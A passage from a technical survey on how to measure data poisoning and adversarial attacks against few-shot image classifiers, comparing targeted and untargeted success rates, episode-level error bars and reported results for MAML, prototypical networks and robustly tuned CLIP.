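For trigger attacks, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds the trigger only to test inputs whose true class is not the attacker's label, and counts how many the classifier gives that label. Including inputs from the attacker's class would inflate the success rate, because the classifier can give them that label without being affected by the trigger. For example, if the attacker's label is "dog" in a balanced five-way episode, an attack might work on half of the other animals.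 It would appear to work on about 60% of inputs if the evaluator included the dogs and the classifier recognised them all.

A success rate can also count whole attacks instead of queries. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, an attack succeeds if at least a set share of the targeted group gets the attacker's label. The attack that got 73% of cats classified as foxes would succeed with a threshold of 70% and fail with one of 80%. Under this definition, a success rate of 90% means nine attacks in ten met the threshold, not that nine queries in ten got the wrong label.

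### A ruined class behind unchanged accuracy

In *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), which is not a few-shot study, an attack left mean accuracy unchanged. Dahme trained a network on about 9,600 street recordings to recognise six kinds of vehicle. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The attacker relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the whole dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training set. In three training runs, the poisoned network labelled 95.7% of unseen trucks "car", with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 100%. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

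When classes differ in size, mean accuracy weights each recall by the class's share $\beta_k$ of the test inputs:

$$A=\sum_k \beta_k r_k$$

Dahme concludes that ruining one class can lower accuracy by at most its share $\beta$, whatever the architecture or method of attack. This is true of the direct loss, which is at most $\beta_t r_t$, but it leaves out spillover onto other classes. In the invented episode, the attack that moved cats among the owls lowered accuracy by 21.3 points, although cats are only 20% of the queries. The bound therefore holds only if the other classes do not lose accuracy on balance. With the vehicle recordings, a 4-point fall in recall on cars would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, more than misclassifying every truck could. Relabelling trucks as cars is unlikely to reduce recall on cars, because it makes the network more likely to predict "car".

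The bound also does not explain why accuracy stayed exactly the same. If the clean network had recognised nearly all trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme does not report clean recall for trucks, so the network may have recognised them poorly even before the attack. Alternatively, the relabelling may have improved recall for cars, where a gain of 3 points would cancel the loss. The figures also come from few trucks. The success rates of 95.7% and 94.9% match 112 and 111 successes in 117 attempts, which would be 39 test trucks in each of three runs. At the highest poisoning rate, the attack requires 192 relabelled trucks, more than the roughly 182 in the training set, and accuracy still fell by only 1.2 points.

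A network that answered "car" every time would score 84.4% on this data, so the other vehicles could have little effect on accuracy. In a balanced episode with six classes, where every class has equal weight, misclassifying nearly all trucks could lower accuracy by up to 16 points. A normal few-shot benchmark has several hundred episodes, enough that even a 5-point drop is clearly larger than the sampling error.

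That protection comes from the way researchers build benchmarks, and it can disappear in two ways. First, a deployed classifier may not receive balanced queries. If only 2% of users' photographs show cats, misclassifying every cat lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, even though the support set has five photographs of each animal. Second, averaging over random episodes can make the measured drop smaller. Suppose an attacker poisons one class in a pool of 20, and the evaluator draws five-way episodes from the whole pool. The poisoned class appears in a quarter of them, so without spillover the average drop is $r_t/20$ instead of $r_t/5$. To measure a one-class attack, the evaluator should draw only episodes that contain the target class.

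### What an average over targets leaves out

A success rate averaged over many targets can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Xu and colleagues who attacked MAML) provide the best evidence in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They studied chosen-label attacks on single images in ordinary classifiers. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images. They tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels for each of 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, and repeated every attack eight times with new random starting weights.

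The average success rate was 78.94%, but few of the 900 combinations of picture and label had a rate close to that. The attack worked all eight times for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which pictures would be easy to attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and recorded how often the networks labelled each picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the aeroplanes that the networks labelled correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on those they labelled correctly least often.

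Part of this gap may come from pictures that the clean classifier already got wrong. For example, attacks on one car picture succeeded 98.61% of the time, but the clean classifier had labeled that picture correctly in under 3% of checks. In a later comparison of wrong labels, Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. Those attacks would have succeeded without any poisoning.

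A further experiment controls for this and comes closest to current few-shot practice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues froze a pretrained network and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using 250 images per class. They attacked only pictures that every clean run had classified correctly at the end of training. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded on 49.8% of the most consistent pictures and 94.7% of the least consistent. For the Feature Collision attack, the rates were 1.2% and 28.4%. Vulnerability therefore varies widely even among pictures the classifier gets right.

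The attack budget affects whether these differences are visible. For dogs, attacks that altered 1% of the training images succeeded on 96.3% of the consistent pictures and 98.8% of the inconsistent ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. Testing only at 1% would have suggested that all dogs were about equally vulnerable.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case. This is the worst case for the attacker, so it is a good test of an attack. Someone judging a classifier instead needs to know which inputs an attacker can flip every time. For a few-shot learner, a practical approach is to publish the success rate for each target or episode. The consistency score may not help to find the weak ones, since it failed to predict vulnerability on the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset. Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure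 to the dataset's 500 training images per class, which they consider too few for stable training, and a few-shot learner has far fewer.

### Which episodes enter the average

Evaluators sometimes drop episodes in which the learner does badly before any attack. Xu and colleagues attacked only those miniImageNet episodes on which MAML scored above 55%, because they saw no point in attacking a learner that had already failed. With one adaptation step, this filter raised MAML's clean accuracy from 58.8% to 63.3%. The filter is defensible, but filtered experiments measure only how far an attack can damage a learner that was working. Accuracy also has further to fall when it starts higher, so drops from filtered and unfiltered experiments are not comparable.

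Filtering can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Some episodes pass the threshold through luck with their queries, so if the evaluator then tests the attacked learner on new queries, accuracy will tend to fall even if the attack did nothing. A random-noise control can detect this. The evaluator adds noise to the same number of support images as the attack, with the same limit on the size of the changes, and measures accuracy in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, noise on one to ten images left accuracy between 62.2% and 63.0%, so neither the filter nor noise alone can explain a large drop. The control does not show that the attack found the most harmful changes.

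### Error bars over episodes

The 95% interval for mean accuracy over $T$ episodes is $\pm1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between episodes. Running more episodes narrows the interval but does not reduce $\sigma$. In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) ran 500 five-way one-shot episodes and got a mean of 68.96%, with an interval from 68.07% to 69.85%. The worst episode scored 37.33%. The interval, less than one point on either side of the mean, understates the uncertainty for a user with one support set, because accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

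Fu and colleagues propose reporting the accuracy of the worst episode and the average accuracy of the ten worst. Both tend to fall as the evaluator runs more episodes, because a larger sample is likely to include worse ones. A fixed percentile, such as the accuracy that 95% of episodes exceed, would make papers easier to compare.

Even for the mean, the usual confidence interval can be too narrow. The test part of miniImageNet has 12,000 images, but 600 five-way episodes, each with 25 support images and 75 queries, need 60,000, so each image appears about five times on average. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that such an interval accounts for drawing new episodes from the same images, but not for drawing new images. On a set of 840 texture photographs, a linear classifier on CLIP features scored 79.59% ± 0.52 when episodes could share images.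 When they could not, there were only enough images for about eight episodes, and the score was 84.00% ± 4.50.

Running the clean and attacked learners on the same episodes recovers some of this precision. An episode that is hard for one learner is usually hard for another, and taking the difference within each episode removes that shared difficulty. For a clean accuracy $A$ and an attacked accuracy $B$,

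$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the accuracies of two methods on traffic signs. If each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of their difference would be about 14 points with separately drawn episodes and 8 points with shared ones. Across 135 comparisons of few-shot methods without shared images, pairing the methods on the same episodes raised the number with a clear winner from 57 to 94. When measuring an attack, the benefit of pairing depends on how strongly attacked accuracy is correlated with clean accuracy, and it will be small if the attack reduces accuracy to chance in every episode.

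Target-class recall has a larger sampling error than mean accuracy because it uses 15 queries per episode instead of 75. At a recall of 80%, the error is about 10 points per episode, compared with about 5 for mean accuracy. But an attack that affects only the target class changes recall five times as much as it changes the mean, while the sampling error is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large. We therefore need fewer episodes to detect such an attack with recall, and this advantage grows when gains in the other classes cancel part of the drop in the mean.

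## Testing altered queries: any wrong label or a chosen one

In *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume an attacker who can manipulate any query image but has no access to the support set. The learner therefore adapts to clean examples, and after that it is an ordinary classifier with fixed weights. Evaluators can test it with attacks developed for ordinary image classifiers, and most of the evidence on how well those attacks work comes from such classifiers.

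To ruin a whole class this way, an attacker has to alter its queries one at a time. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the adapted classifier gives to class $k$ for input $x$, let $y$ be the true class, and let $\delta$ be a change of at most ε per pixel. An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the true label:

$$\max_{\delta}\; -\ln p_y(x+\delta)$$

A chosen-label attacker lowers the loss on the wrong label $t$:

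$$\min_{\delta}\; -\ln p_t(x+\delta)$$

Some attacks raise the difference $z_t - z_y$ between two of the raw scores $z_k$ from which the classifier computes these probabilities. Once the difference is positive, the classifier mislabels the query, because the true class no longer has the highest score. It may still not assign the label $t$, since a third class can score higher than both.

### How the two success rates are linked

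Suppose an ideal attack finds a harmful change whenever one exists within ε. For a cat query $x$, let $R_t(x)$ be 1 if some permitted change makes the classifier answer $t$, and 0 otherwise. An untargeted attack succeeds if at least one wrong label is reachable, so its result is the largest of the $R_t(x)$. The largest of several zeros and ones is at least as big as each of them and no bigger than their sum. Averaging over all cat queries gives

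$$\max_{t\neq y} s_t \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{t\neq y} s_t\Big)$$

where $s_t$ is the success rate for the chosen label $t$ and $u$ is the untargeted success rate. The untargeted rate equals the lower limit if every vulnerable cat can be turned into the easiest label. It equals the sum if each vulnerable cat has only one reachable wrong label.

Suppose the chosen-label rate is 10% for every wrong label. A five-way episode has four wrong labels, so the untargeted rate lies between 10% and 40%. A 20-way episode has 19, and their rates sum to 190%, so the untargeted rate can be anything from 10% to 100%. If the labels were reachable independently, the untargeted rate would be 34% in the five-way episode and 86% in the 20-way episode.

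The range is narrower when success rates differ between labels. If the attacker can turn 30% of cats into foxes, 8% into dogs, 1% into owls and 1% into hares, the average is still 10%, but the untargeted rate must be between 30% and 40%. If a paper reports only the success rate for a randomly chosen label, which is this average, readers can conclude only that the untargeted rate is between that figure and $N-1$ times it.

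With a prototype classifier, adding classes can raise the untargeted success rate and lower the chosen-label success rate. Suppose a user adds 15 classes to a five-way episode and keeps the same encoder, so the five old prototypes don't move. Any change that brought a cat query closer to the fox prototype than to the cat prototype still causes a mistake, and the new prototypes allow more mistakes. The untargeted success rate over all cat queries can therefore only rise or stay the same. But a query that must be labelled "fox" now also has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the 15 new ones, so that success rate can only fall or stay the same. A 20-way test can thus make the same encoder look weaker under untargeted attack and stronger under chosen-label attack than a five-way test does. Results from papers with different $N$ are not comparable on either measure unless the tests are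 rerun with equal $N$. This argument is only approximate for learners that refit their weights when classes are added.

Real attacks miss some changes that would fool the classifier, so measured success rates can break these limits. If a chosen-label attack succeeds more often than an untargeted attack on the same queries with the same ε, the untargeted attack has missed some changes that work, and the reported accuracy under that attack is too high.

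### Easiest, random or hardest label

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three ways to choose the target label. In the average case, the evaluator picks a wrong label at random. In the other two, the evaluator attacks every wrong label and reports either the easiest (the best case for the attacker) or the hardest (the worst case).

An attack's success can depend on whether it must produce any wrong label or a chosen one. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by the same amount, succeeded on 99% of images when the target was the easiest wrong label to produce, 51% when it was random and 1% when it was the hardest. On ImageNet, the method produced some wrong label for every image, but a randomly chosen target label for only 2%.

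Carlini and Wagner's own attack reached 100% on CIFAR-10 whether the target was the easiest label, a random one or the hardest, because they counted a success however large the change had to be. Harder labels needed larger changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.0092 for the easiest label, 0.013 for a random one and 0.019 for the hardest. With ε fixed at 0.01, the attack would probably reach the easiest label for many images and the hardest for few.

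Some evaluators use one target label for all inputs, which makes the result depend on that label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a chosen-label attack that uses CLIP to fool other networks. The attack succeeded 95.3% of the time with the label "bicycle" and 14.6% with "road" against a ResNet trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. It succeeded 93.1% of the time with "road" against a vision transformer. The paper attributes these differences to networks recognising some classes by features, such as colour, that small changes cannot easily imitate. A low success rate for one label is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

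### Trying each wrong label in turn

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label and keeping the closest success. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the loss of accuracy with an example in which the input is a single number and there are one true class and two wrong ones. Increasing the input raises the score of the first wrong class, but never enough to overtake the true class within ε. Decreasing it lets the second wrong class overtake the true class. An untargeted search follows whichever wrong score is currently higher, so from half of all starting points it moves towards the class that cannot win and stops at the limit. Two random starts therefore find the mistake 75% of the time, while one run for each wrong label always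 finds it.

Gowal and colleagues prove that $N-1$ runs, one per wrong label, always find the most harmful change if the scores are linear in the input within the permitted range. In a million simulated linear classifiers with three classes, an untargeted search with two starts found 96.16% of the mistakes that existed. It found only 92.39% when just one wrong label was reachable, which is the more common situation for a good classifier.

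Prototypical networks fit this reasoning fairly well. Their scores are negative squared distances, so for a feature vector $f$ and prototypes $c_t$ and $c_y$,

$$z_t - z_y = 2f\cdot(c_t-c_y) + \|c_y\|^2 - \|c_t\|^2$$

which is linear in $f$. The encoder that turns pixels into $f$ is not linear, so the guarantee does not carry over exactly. But Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 behave almost linearly close to real images.

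On such networks, trying each label gained only a little over a well-tuned untargeted search. With equal computing time, it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, against 44.51% for untargeted PGD. Another robust network, listed at 56.53% on its public leaderboard, fell to 53.70% under untargeted PGD and 53.07% when each label was tried, so most of the drop came from tuning the search better. On handwritten digits, where the robust network was far from linear, untargeted PGD with many restarts did slightly better than trying each label. Small gains could still change how networks compared. Untargeted PGD made an ImageNet network with noise-removing layers look more robust than a standard one, but trying each label showed that the two were about equal.

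Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which has become a standard test. It combines four attacks, two of which target nine wrong labels in turn, using 100 steps per run. They applied it to over 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, for 13 of the classifiers, found accuracy under attack more than 10 points below the published figure.

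Croce and Hein also found a fault in the usual cross-entropy loss that may affect few-shot learners. If the classifier gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to step in. For one CIFAR-10 network, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work. Squared distances between long feature vectors can be large, so an evaluator of a prototypical network should check for zero gradients. Their own loss for chosen labels avoids the problem by dividing by a difference between scores. It uses the fourth-highest score, so it works in a five-way episode but not in a two-way or three-way one.

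A test that aims at labels in this way is still untargeted if it counts any wrong label as a success. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, direct searches at the nine most likely wrong classes but accept any misclassification that results. They also provide some evidence against relying on these searches alone. They let an algorithm choose the most useful way to divide 12,000 passes through the network among different attacks. When ε limited the change to each pixel, as it does here, the algorithm gave only 100 passes to searches aimed at a label and most of the rest to random restarts. When ε limited the overall Euclidean size of the change, it gave aimed searches 4,700.

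In a five-way episode, an evaluator can practically run both untargeted and targeted tests because each query has only four wrong labels. Targeting every wrong label for 75 queries takes 300 runs, compared with 74,925 for 75 images with all of ImageNet's labels. These 300 runs also give the success rate for every pair of true and chosen labels, if the evaluator lets each run continue until it reaches its chosen label or uses up its steps.

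### The first robust few-shot learners

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, tested ordinary few-shot learners against altered queries. They used untargeted PGD with 20 steps of 2/255 and an ε of 8/255, or eight brightness levels. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, the attack reduced the accuracy of three learners from 70% to 78% on clean queries to 0.00%.

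Their remedy, adversarial querying, changes how the encoder learns before it meets any test episode. In each training episode:

1. The learner adapts to a clean support set.
2. PGD alters the queries to raise the loss of the adapted classifier.
3. Training updates the initial weights so that the adapted classifier does better on the altered queries.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried altering the support images during training. This did not help with MAML, where accuracy under attack was 22.55%, compared with 23.07% when they altered only the queries. Adapting only the final layer to each task raised accuracy under attack to 25.15% and clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06%.

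Li and colleagues also trained on altered queries, adding a penalty for differences between the clean and altered versions of an image. They used DN4, a learner that compares many local features of each image, and tested it on 3,000 five-way 5-shot tasks. Their attack was untargeted too, but much milder. It used a step size of 1/255 and, by their formula, about three steps at an ε of 0.01 and one at 0.003.

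The table compares the two studies on 5-shot miniImageNet. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet keep the encoder fixed and fit a linear classifier to each support set.

| Learner | Training | ε | PGD steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | Ordinary | 0.031 | 20 | 70.23% | 0.00% |
| Prototypical network | Adversarial querying | 0.031 | 20 | 52.04% | 27.99% |
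| R2-D2 | Ordinary | 0.031 | 20 | 73.02% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2 | Adversarial querying | 0.031 | 20 | 57.87% | 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet | Ordinary | 0.031 | 20 | 78.12% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | Adversarial querying | 0.031 | 20 | 60.71% | 28.08% |
| DN4 | Ordinary | 0.01 | about 3 | 70.88% | 0.80% |
| DN4 | Li and colleagues' method | 0.003 | about 1 | 67.67% | 56.49% |
| DN4 | Li and colleagues' method | 0.01 | about 3 | 67.67% | 32.44% |

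R2-D2 faced a stronger attack than DN4, with changes three times as large and about seven times as many search steps, so their similar accuracies under attack (31.52% and 32.44%) do not show equal robustness. DN4's accuracy under attack falls by 24 points when ε rises from 0.003 to 0.01. Accuracy under attack also depends on the dataset. Under the attack of Goldblum and colleagues, an ordinary MAML learner kept 82.28% accuracy on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and 0.03% on miniImageNet.

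Goldblum and colleagues checked their search by repeating it from 20 random starts, which lowered R2-D2's accuracy only from 31.52% to 30.31%. The search Li and colleagues used looks less reliable. Against ordinary DN4 at an ε of 0.003, PGD left 19.33% accuracy, while the one-step fast gradient sign method left 17.25%. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as a one-step method, so it probably failed to find some alterations that cause mistakes.

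Accuracy under attack also needs a different baseline from clean accuracy. A classifier that assigns every query the same label is unaffected by altered queries and scores 20% on a balanced five-way task. With one support image per class, prototypical networks trained by adversarial querying scored 17.69% under attack on miniImageNet, and R2-D2 scored 20.59%. Neither clearly beat the constant classifier, although their clean accuracies were 33.31% and 37.91%.

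Both studies report mean accuracy over all classes, which can hide a class that almost always fails.

### Robust tuning of CLIP

Most recent work adapts CLIP with altered training images instead of training an encoder from scratch. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds small trainable matrices to the network. At the mildest setting, training on altered images lowered clean accuracy by up to 22.58 points with one image per class, but by only 2.24 points with 16. With 16 images, accuracy under PGD rose by at least 29 points. These figures are averages over datasets for untargeted attacks.

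*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead learns the text prompt, from 16 images per class, and tests it with PGD-100, also counting any wrong label as a successful attack. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 71.76% on clean images and 41.81% under attack. Accuracy under attack was 77.93% on Caltech101, which has about 100 object classes, and 25.87% on ImageNet, which has about ten times as many. With more classes, an attack has more wrong labels it can produce, but clean accuracy was also much lower on ImageNet, at 58.40% against 94.73% on Caltech101.

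The same paper tests classes that had no training images, which CLIP recognises by name alone. Clean accuracy on these classes was 53.88%, a quarter lower than on the training classes, and accuracy under attack was 26.29%, more than a third lower. So robustness carried over to new classes less well than clean accuracy did.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that longer training can widen the gap in robustness between training classes and new ones. They tuned prompts on Caltech101 and tested them with untargeted PGD at an ε of 4/255. As training continued, the loss under attack stayed stable on the training classes but rose on new ones. They think the prompt learns to undo the patterns that the attack adds to images of the training classes, which doesn't help with other classes. Their method trains "decoy" prompts to pick up those patterns and pushes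 the real prompt away from them. A test on the training classes can therefore overstate how robust the classifier will be when a user adds a class.

*ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) reports that its prototype-based learner keeps its accuracy up to an ε of 0.30. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 77 brightness levels, almost ten times the limit at which adversarial querying left R2-D2 with 31.52% accuracy. The paper follows Goldblum and colleagues in using the true labels to generate altered images, so the attack is untargeted. A result so far above those of other robust learners is more likely to come from a weak search than from a strong defence. A sensible first check would be to target each wrong label in turn, with 100 or more steps per run.

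Testing at a single ε can also rank learners in the wrong order. Scionis and colleagues ranked ten robust ImageNet networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and every network moved at least two places in the ranking when they varied the limit on the change to each pixel. Plotting each learner's accuracy against ε shows where the order changes.

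## Running both attacks with the same budget on the same learner

An attacker who can alter a few support photographs rather than queries can target one class or the whole episode. Xu and colleagues tried both attacks on the same learners, altering the same number of photographs with the same ε.

The experiments used 5-way 5-shot episodes from miniImageNet, with an ε of 8/255, and from Omniglot, with an ε of 0.3. The Omniglot ε is almost ten times as large, so results on the two datasets are not comparable. Each result is an average over 100 test episodes, and the miniImageNet episodes had all passed the 55% accuracy filter. If accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 8 points, 100 episodes give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.6 points.

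### Tracing the loss back through adaptation

Xu and colleagues call their method MetaAttacker. In each round, the attacker computes the adapted learner's loss on the clean support photographs and backpropagates it to the pixels of the altered ones.

For MAML, this calculation has to go through the update of the network's weights. Let $x$ be the pixels of one altered photograph, $L_{S'}$ the loss that the learner reduces on the altered support set, and $L_{\text{att}}$ the loss that the attacker wants to raise. After a single adaptation step, the weights are $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{S'}(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

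$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{att}}}{\partial x}=-\alpha\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\nabla_\theta L_{S'}(\theta)\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta')$$

The term in brackets is the effect of each pixel on the learner's update. The last term is the direction in weight space that raises the attacker's loss fastest. Changing a pixel is therefore worthwhile if it turns the update towards that direction, even if the network responds normally to the altered photograph before adaptation. With five or ten adaptation steps, the attacker backpropagates through all of them.

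The route is shorter in a prototypical network. Changing a pixel changes the photograph's feature vector, and one fifth of that change passes to the class prototype.

### Choosing which photographs to alter

An untargeted attacker who may alter five of 25 photographs has 53,130 possible sets, and one who may alter ten has about 3.3 million. Xu and colleagues use a greedy search, which builds the set one photograph at a time. If such a search tried every remaining photograph at each pick, it would need 115 comparisons to choose five. A greedy search can miss photographs that do little harm alone but a lot together, so the strongest possible attack may harm the learner more than the reported one.

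Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the support set of unaltered photographs that gave the lowest accuracy. Their greedy search chose from 400 photographs per class, replacing one at a time, and went through all the classes three times so that it could revise earlier choices. In one task with a single photograph per class, replacing the snail photograph lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and replacing the red pepper photograph then lowered it to 37%. After the search had also chosen photographs for the other three classes, accuracy was 2.9%.

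On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, MAML's accuracy averaged 57.69% with random support photographs and 10.15% with the worst set that Agarwal and colleagues found. Prototypical networks fell from 70.60% to 9.53%. Their attacker has far more freedom than Xu and colleagues' because it selects all 25 photographs and can see the test queries as it does so. Still, an attacker can push accuracy below chance without altering any pixels, so an evaluator should say whether the attacker selected the support photographs, altered them, or both.

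### Untargeted attacks on MAML

The table below shows how Xu and colleagues' untargeted attack affected accuracy on miniImageNet with one adaptation step. Clean accuracy was 43.3 points above chance, and the last column gives the drop as a share of that margin.

| Photographs altered | Accuracy | Drop in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 48.2% | 15.1 | 35% |
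| 2 | 42.6% | 20.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 37.7 | 87% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 47.1 | 109% |

Random noise lowered accuracy by about a point at most, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes rather than their size. The first photograph lowered accuracy the most. The next four lowered it by 5 to 6 points each, and the last five by about 2 points each, when little accuracy was left to lose.

The single-photograph result suggests that the damage spreads beyond the altered photograph's class. Reducing recall to zero on one class of average difficulty, with the others unaffected, would lower mean accuracy by a fifth of 63.3%, or 12.7 points. The attack lowered it by 15.1 points. For one class alone to account for that drop, the search would have had to pick classes with an average recall of at least 75.5% and reduce that recall to zero. More likely, the other classes lost accuracy too, which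 can happen in MAML because all classes share the adapted weights.

More adaptation steps reduced the damage. With five steps, altering five photographs lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 33.0%, compared with 25.6% under attack with one step. Clean accuracy was higher still with ten steps, but Xu and colleagues report it as 66.5% in their table and 65.2% in the text, so the calculated drop varies by 1.3 points depending on the baseline.

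There are two plausible reasons why the attack did less harm with five steps. The extra steps may let the learner fit the 20 clean photographs better, which would make it more robust. Alternatively, the attacker's gradient may be less useful after passing through five updates, in which case the learner is as weak as before but the attacker's search has become less effective. An evaluator can partly separate the two by giving the five-step learner photographs prepared against the one-step learner. If these do more harm than photographs prepared against the five-step learner itself, the less effective search explains the reduced harm.

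### Direct and influence attacks on one class

When the attacker altered all five photographs of the target class on miniImageNet, MAML's recall on that class fell to about 10%, half of what random guessing would give. The figure is approximate because Xu and colleagues present their one-class results only as graphs.

Xu and colleagues compared this kind of direct attack with influence attacks, which alter only another class's photographs. They tested both on MAML, SNAIL and prototypical networks. Influence attacks could harm MAML but had almost no effect on prototypical networks.

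The same altered photograph can harm one learner and not the other. For example, suppose two numbers describe each photograph, and the support set has one photograph per class: a cat at (2, 0), a fox at (0, 0) and a dog at (0, 2). The attacker wants cats misclassified but can alter only the dog photograph, and moves it to (2, 2).

In the prototype classifier, only the dog prototype moves. A cat query at (2, 0) is at distance 0 from the cat prototype and 2 from each of the others, so it is still labelled "cat". The boundary between cats and foxes does not move, because it depends only on the cat and fox prototypes.

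Now take a learner with two weights that all classes share. It computes a score $h=u_1x_1+u_2x_2$ and picks the class whose target score is closest: 2 for cat, 0 for fox and −2 for dog. Its starting weights are $u=(1,-1)$, which give all three clean photographs exactly the right score, so on clean data the weights don't change. The altered dog gets a score of 0 instead of −2. With a loss of $\tfrac12(h-t)^2$, where $t$ is the target score, its gradient is

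$$(h-t)\,x=2\times(2,2)=(4,4)$$

One adaptation step with $\alpha=0.15$ changes the weights to $(0.4,-1.6)$. The cat query at (2, 0) now scores 0.8, which is closer to 0 than to 2, so the learner labels it "fox". An ordinary dog at (0, 2) scores −3.2 and is still labelled "dog". The attacker caused the cat error by altering only one dog photograph. MAML has many more weights and uses a different loss, but an altered photograph can affect other classes in the same way.

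Influence attacks can still have some effect on a prototype classifier. The attacker could move the dog prototype in among the cats, so that some cat queries are classified as dogs. This is hard to do because the dog prototype has to be closer to a query than the cat prototype is. If a cat query is half a unit from the cat prototype, the dog prototype has to land less than half a unit from that query. If another cat query is half a unit from the cat prototype on the opposite side, no position of the dog prototype is close enough to both. When queries are spread evenly around the cat prototype, an influence attack using one other class can cause at most half of them to be misclassified.

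A direct attack has a much easier task, because it only has to move the cat prototype far enough away from the cats.

How MetaAttacker scores its changes may also have made influence attacks look weaker. It scores an influence attack on the same clean cat photographs that form the cat prototype, and these tend to lie closer to the prototype than new cat queries do. The search therefore has to overcome a larger margin on the photographs it scores than on the queries it is meant to affect. A fairer test would use separate cat photographs for scoring, or push the dog features straight towards the cat prototype.

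Xu and colleagues report SNAIL and prototypical networks only on Omniglot, whose handwritten characters are much easier to tell apart than miniImageNet's photographs. When classes are far apart, an attack has to move a prototype further before the network assigns it any queries from another class, so influence attacks might work better against prototypical networks on photographs of similar animals. SNAIL lacks this protection because any support image can affect its prediction on any query.

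These differences between designs matter less if the attacker controls every class. Agarwal and colleagues found no difference in worst-case accuracy between learners that adapt the whole network and those that adapt only the final layer. Prototypes limit how much one class's photographs can harm another class, but they do not protect a class from its own photographs.

### Five altered photographs, two goals

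The fairest comparison in Xu and colleagues' results is MAML on miniImageNet with five adaptation steps and five altered photographs. The untargeted attack reduced mean accuracy from 64.8% to 33.0%, a drop of about 32 points. The one-class attack reduced target-class recall to about 10%. Xu and colleagues do not report accuracy on the other four classes, so we have to infer the effect on the mean. If the other classes were unaffected and the target class started at the average recall of 64.8%, its recall fell by about 55 points and mean accuracy fell by a fifth of that, or about 11 points.

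| | Clean | Untargeted attack | One-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 64.8% | 33.0% | about 54% (inferred, if the other classes were unharmed) |
| Recall of an average class, or of the target class | 64.8% | 33.0% | about 10% |
| Accuracy on the other four classes | 64.8% | 33.0% | not reported |

In the untargeted column, the two lower figures are averages over classes, and individual classes may have done much better or worse.

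Which attack looks stronger depends on the measure. The untargeted attack reduced mean accuracy about three times as much as the one-class attack. But the one-class attack lowered its target class's recall by about 55 percentage points, while the untargeted attack lowered recall by an average of 32 points per class. In relative terms, the one-class attack lowered target-class recall by about 85% and, if the other classes were unharmed, mean accuracy by about 17%.

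The 11-point figure could be too high or too low. If the clean learner's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong labels, about 9% of the queries in each of the other classes would have been labelled as the target class. If the one-class attack sent all of these back to their true classes, mean accuracy would fall by only about 4 points. The attack could also have lowered accuracy on the other classes through the shared weights. For the mean to fall by 32 points, as it did under the untargeted attack, accuracy on those classes would have had to drop from 65% to about 39%. The untargeted result with a single photograph suggests that MAML's other classes can be damaged this way, but only the untargeted search is optimized to cause such damage.

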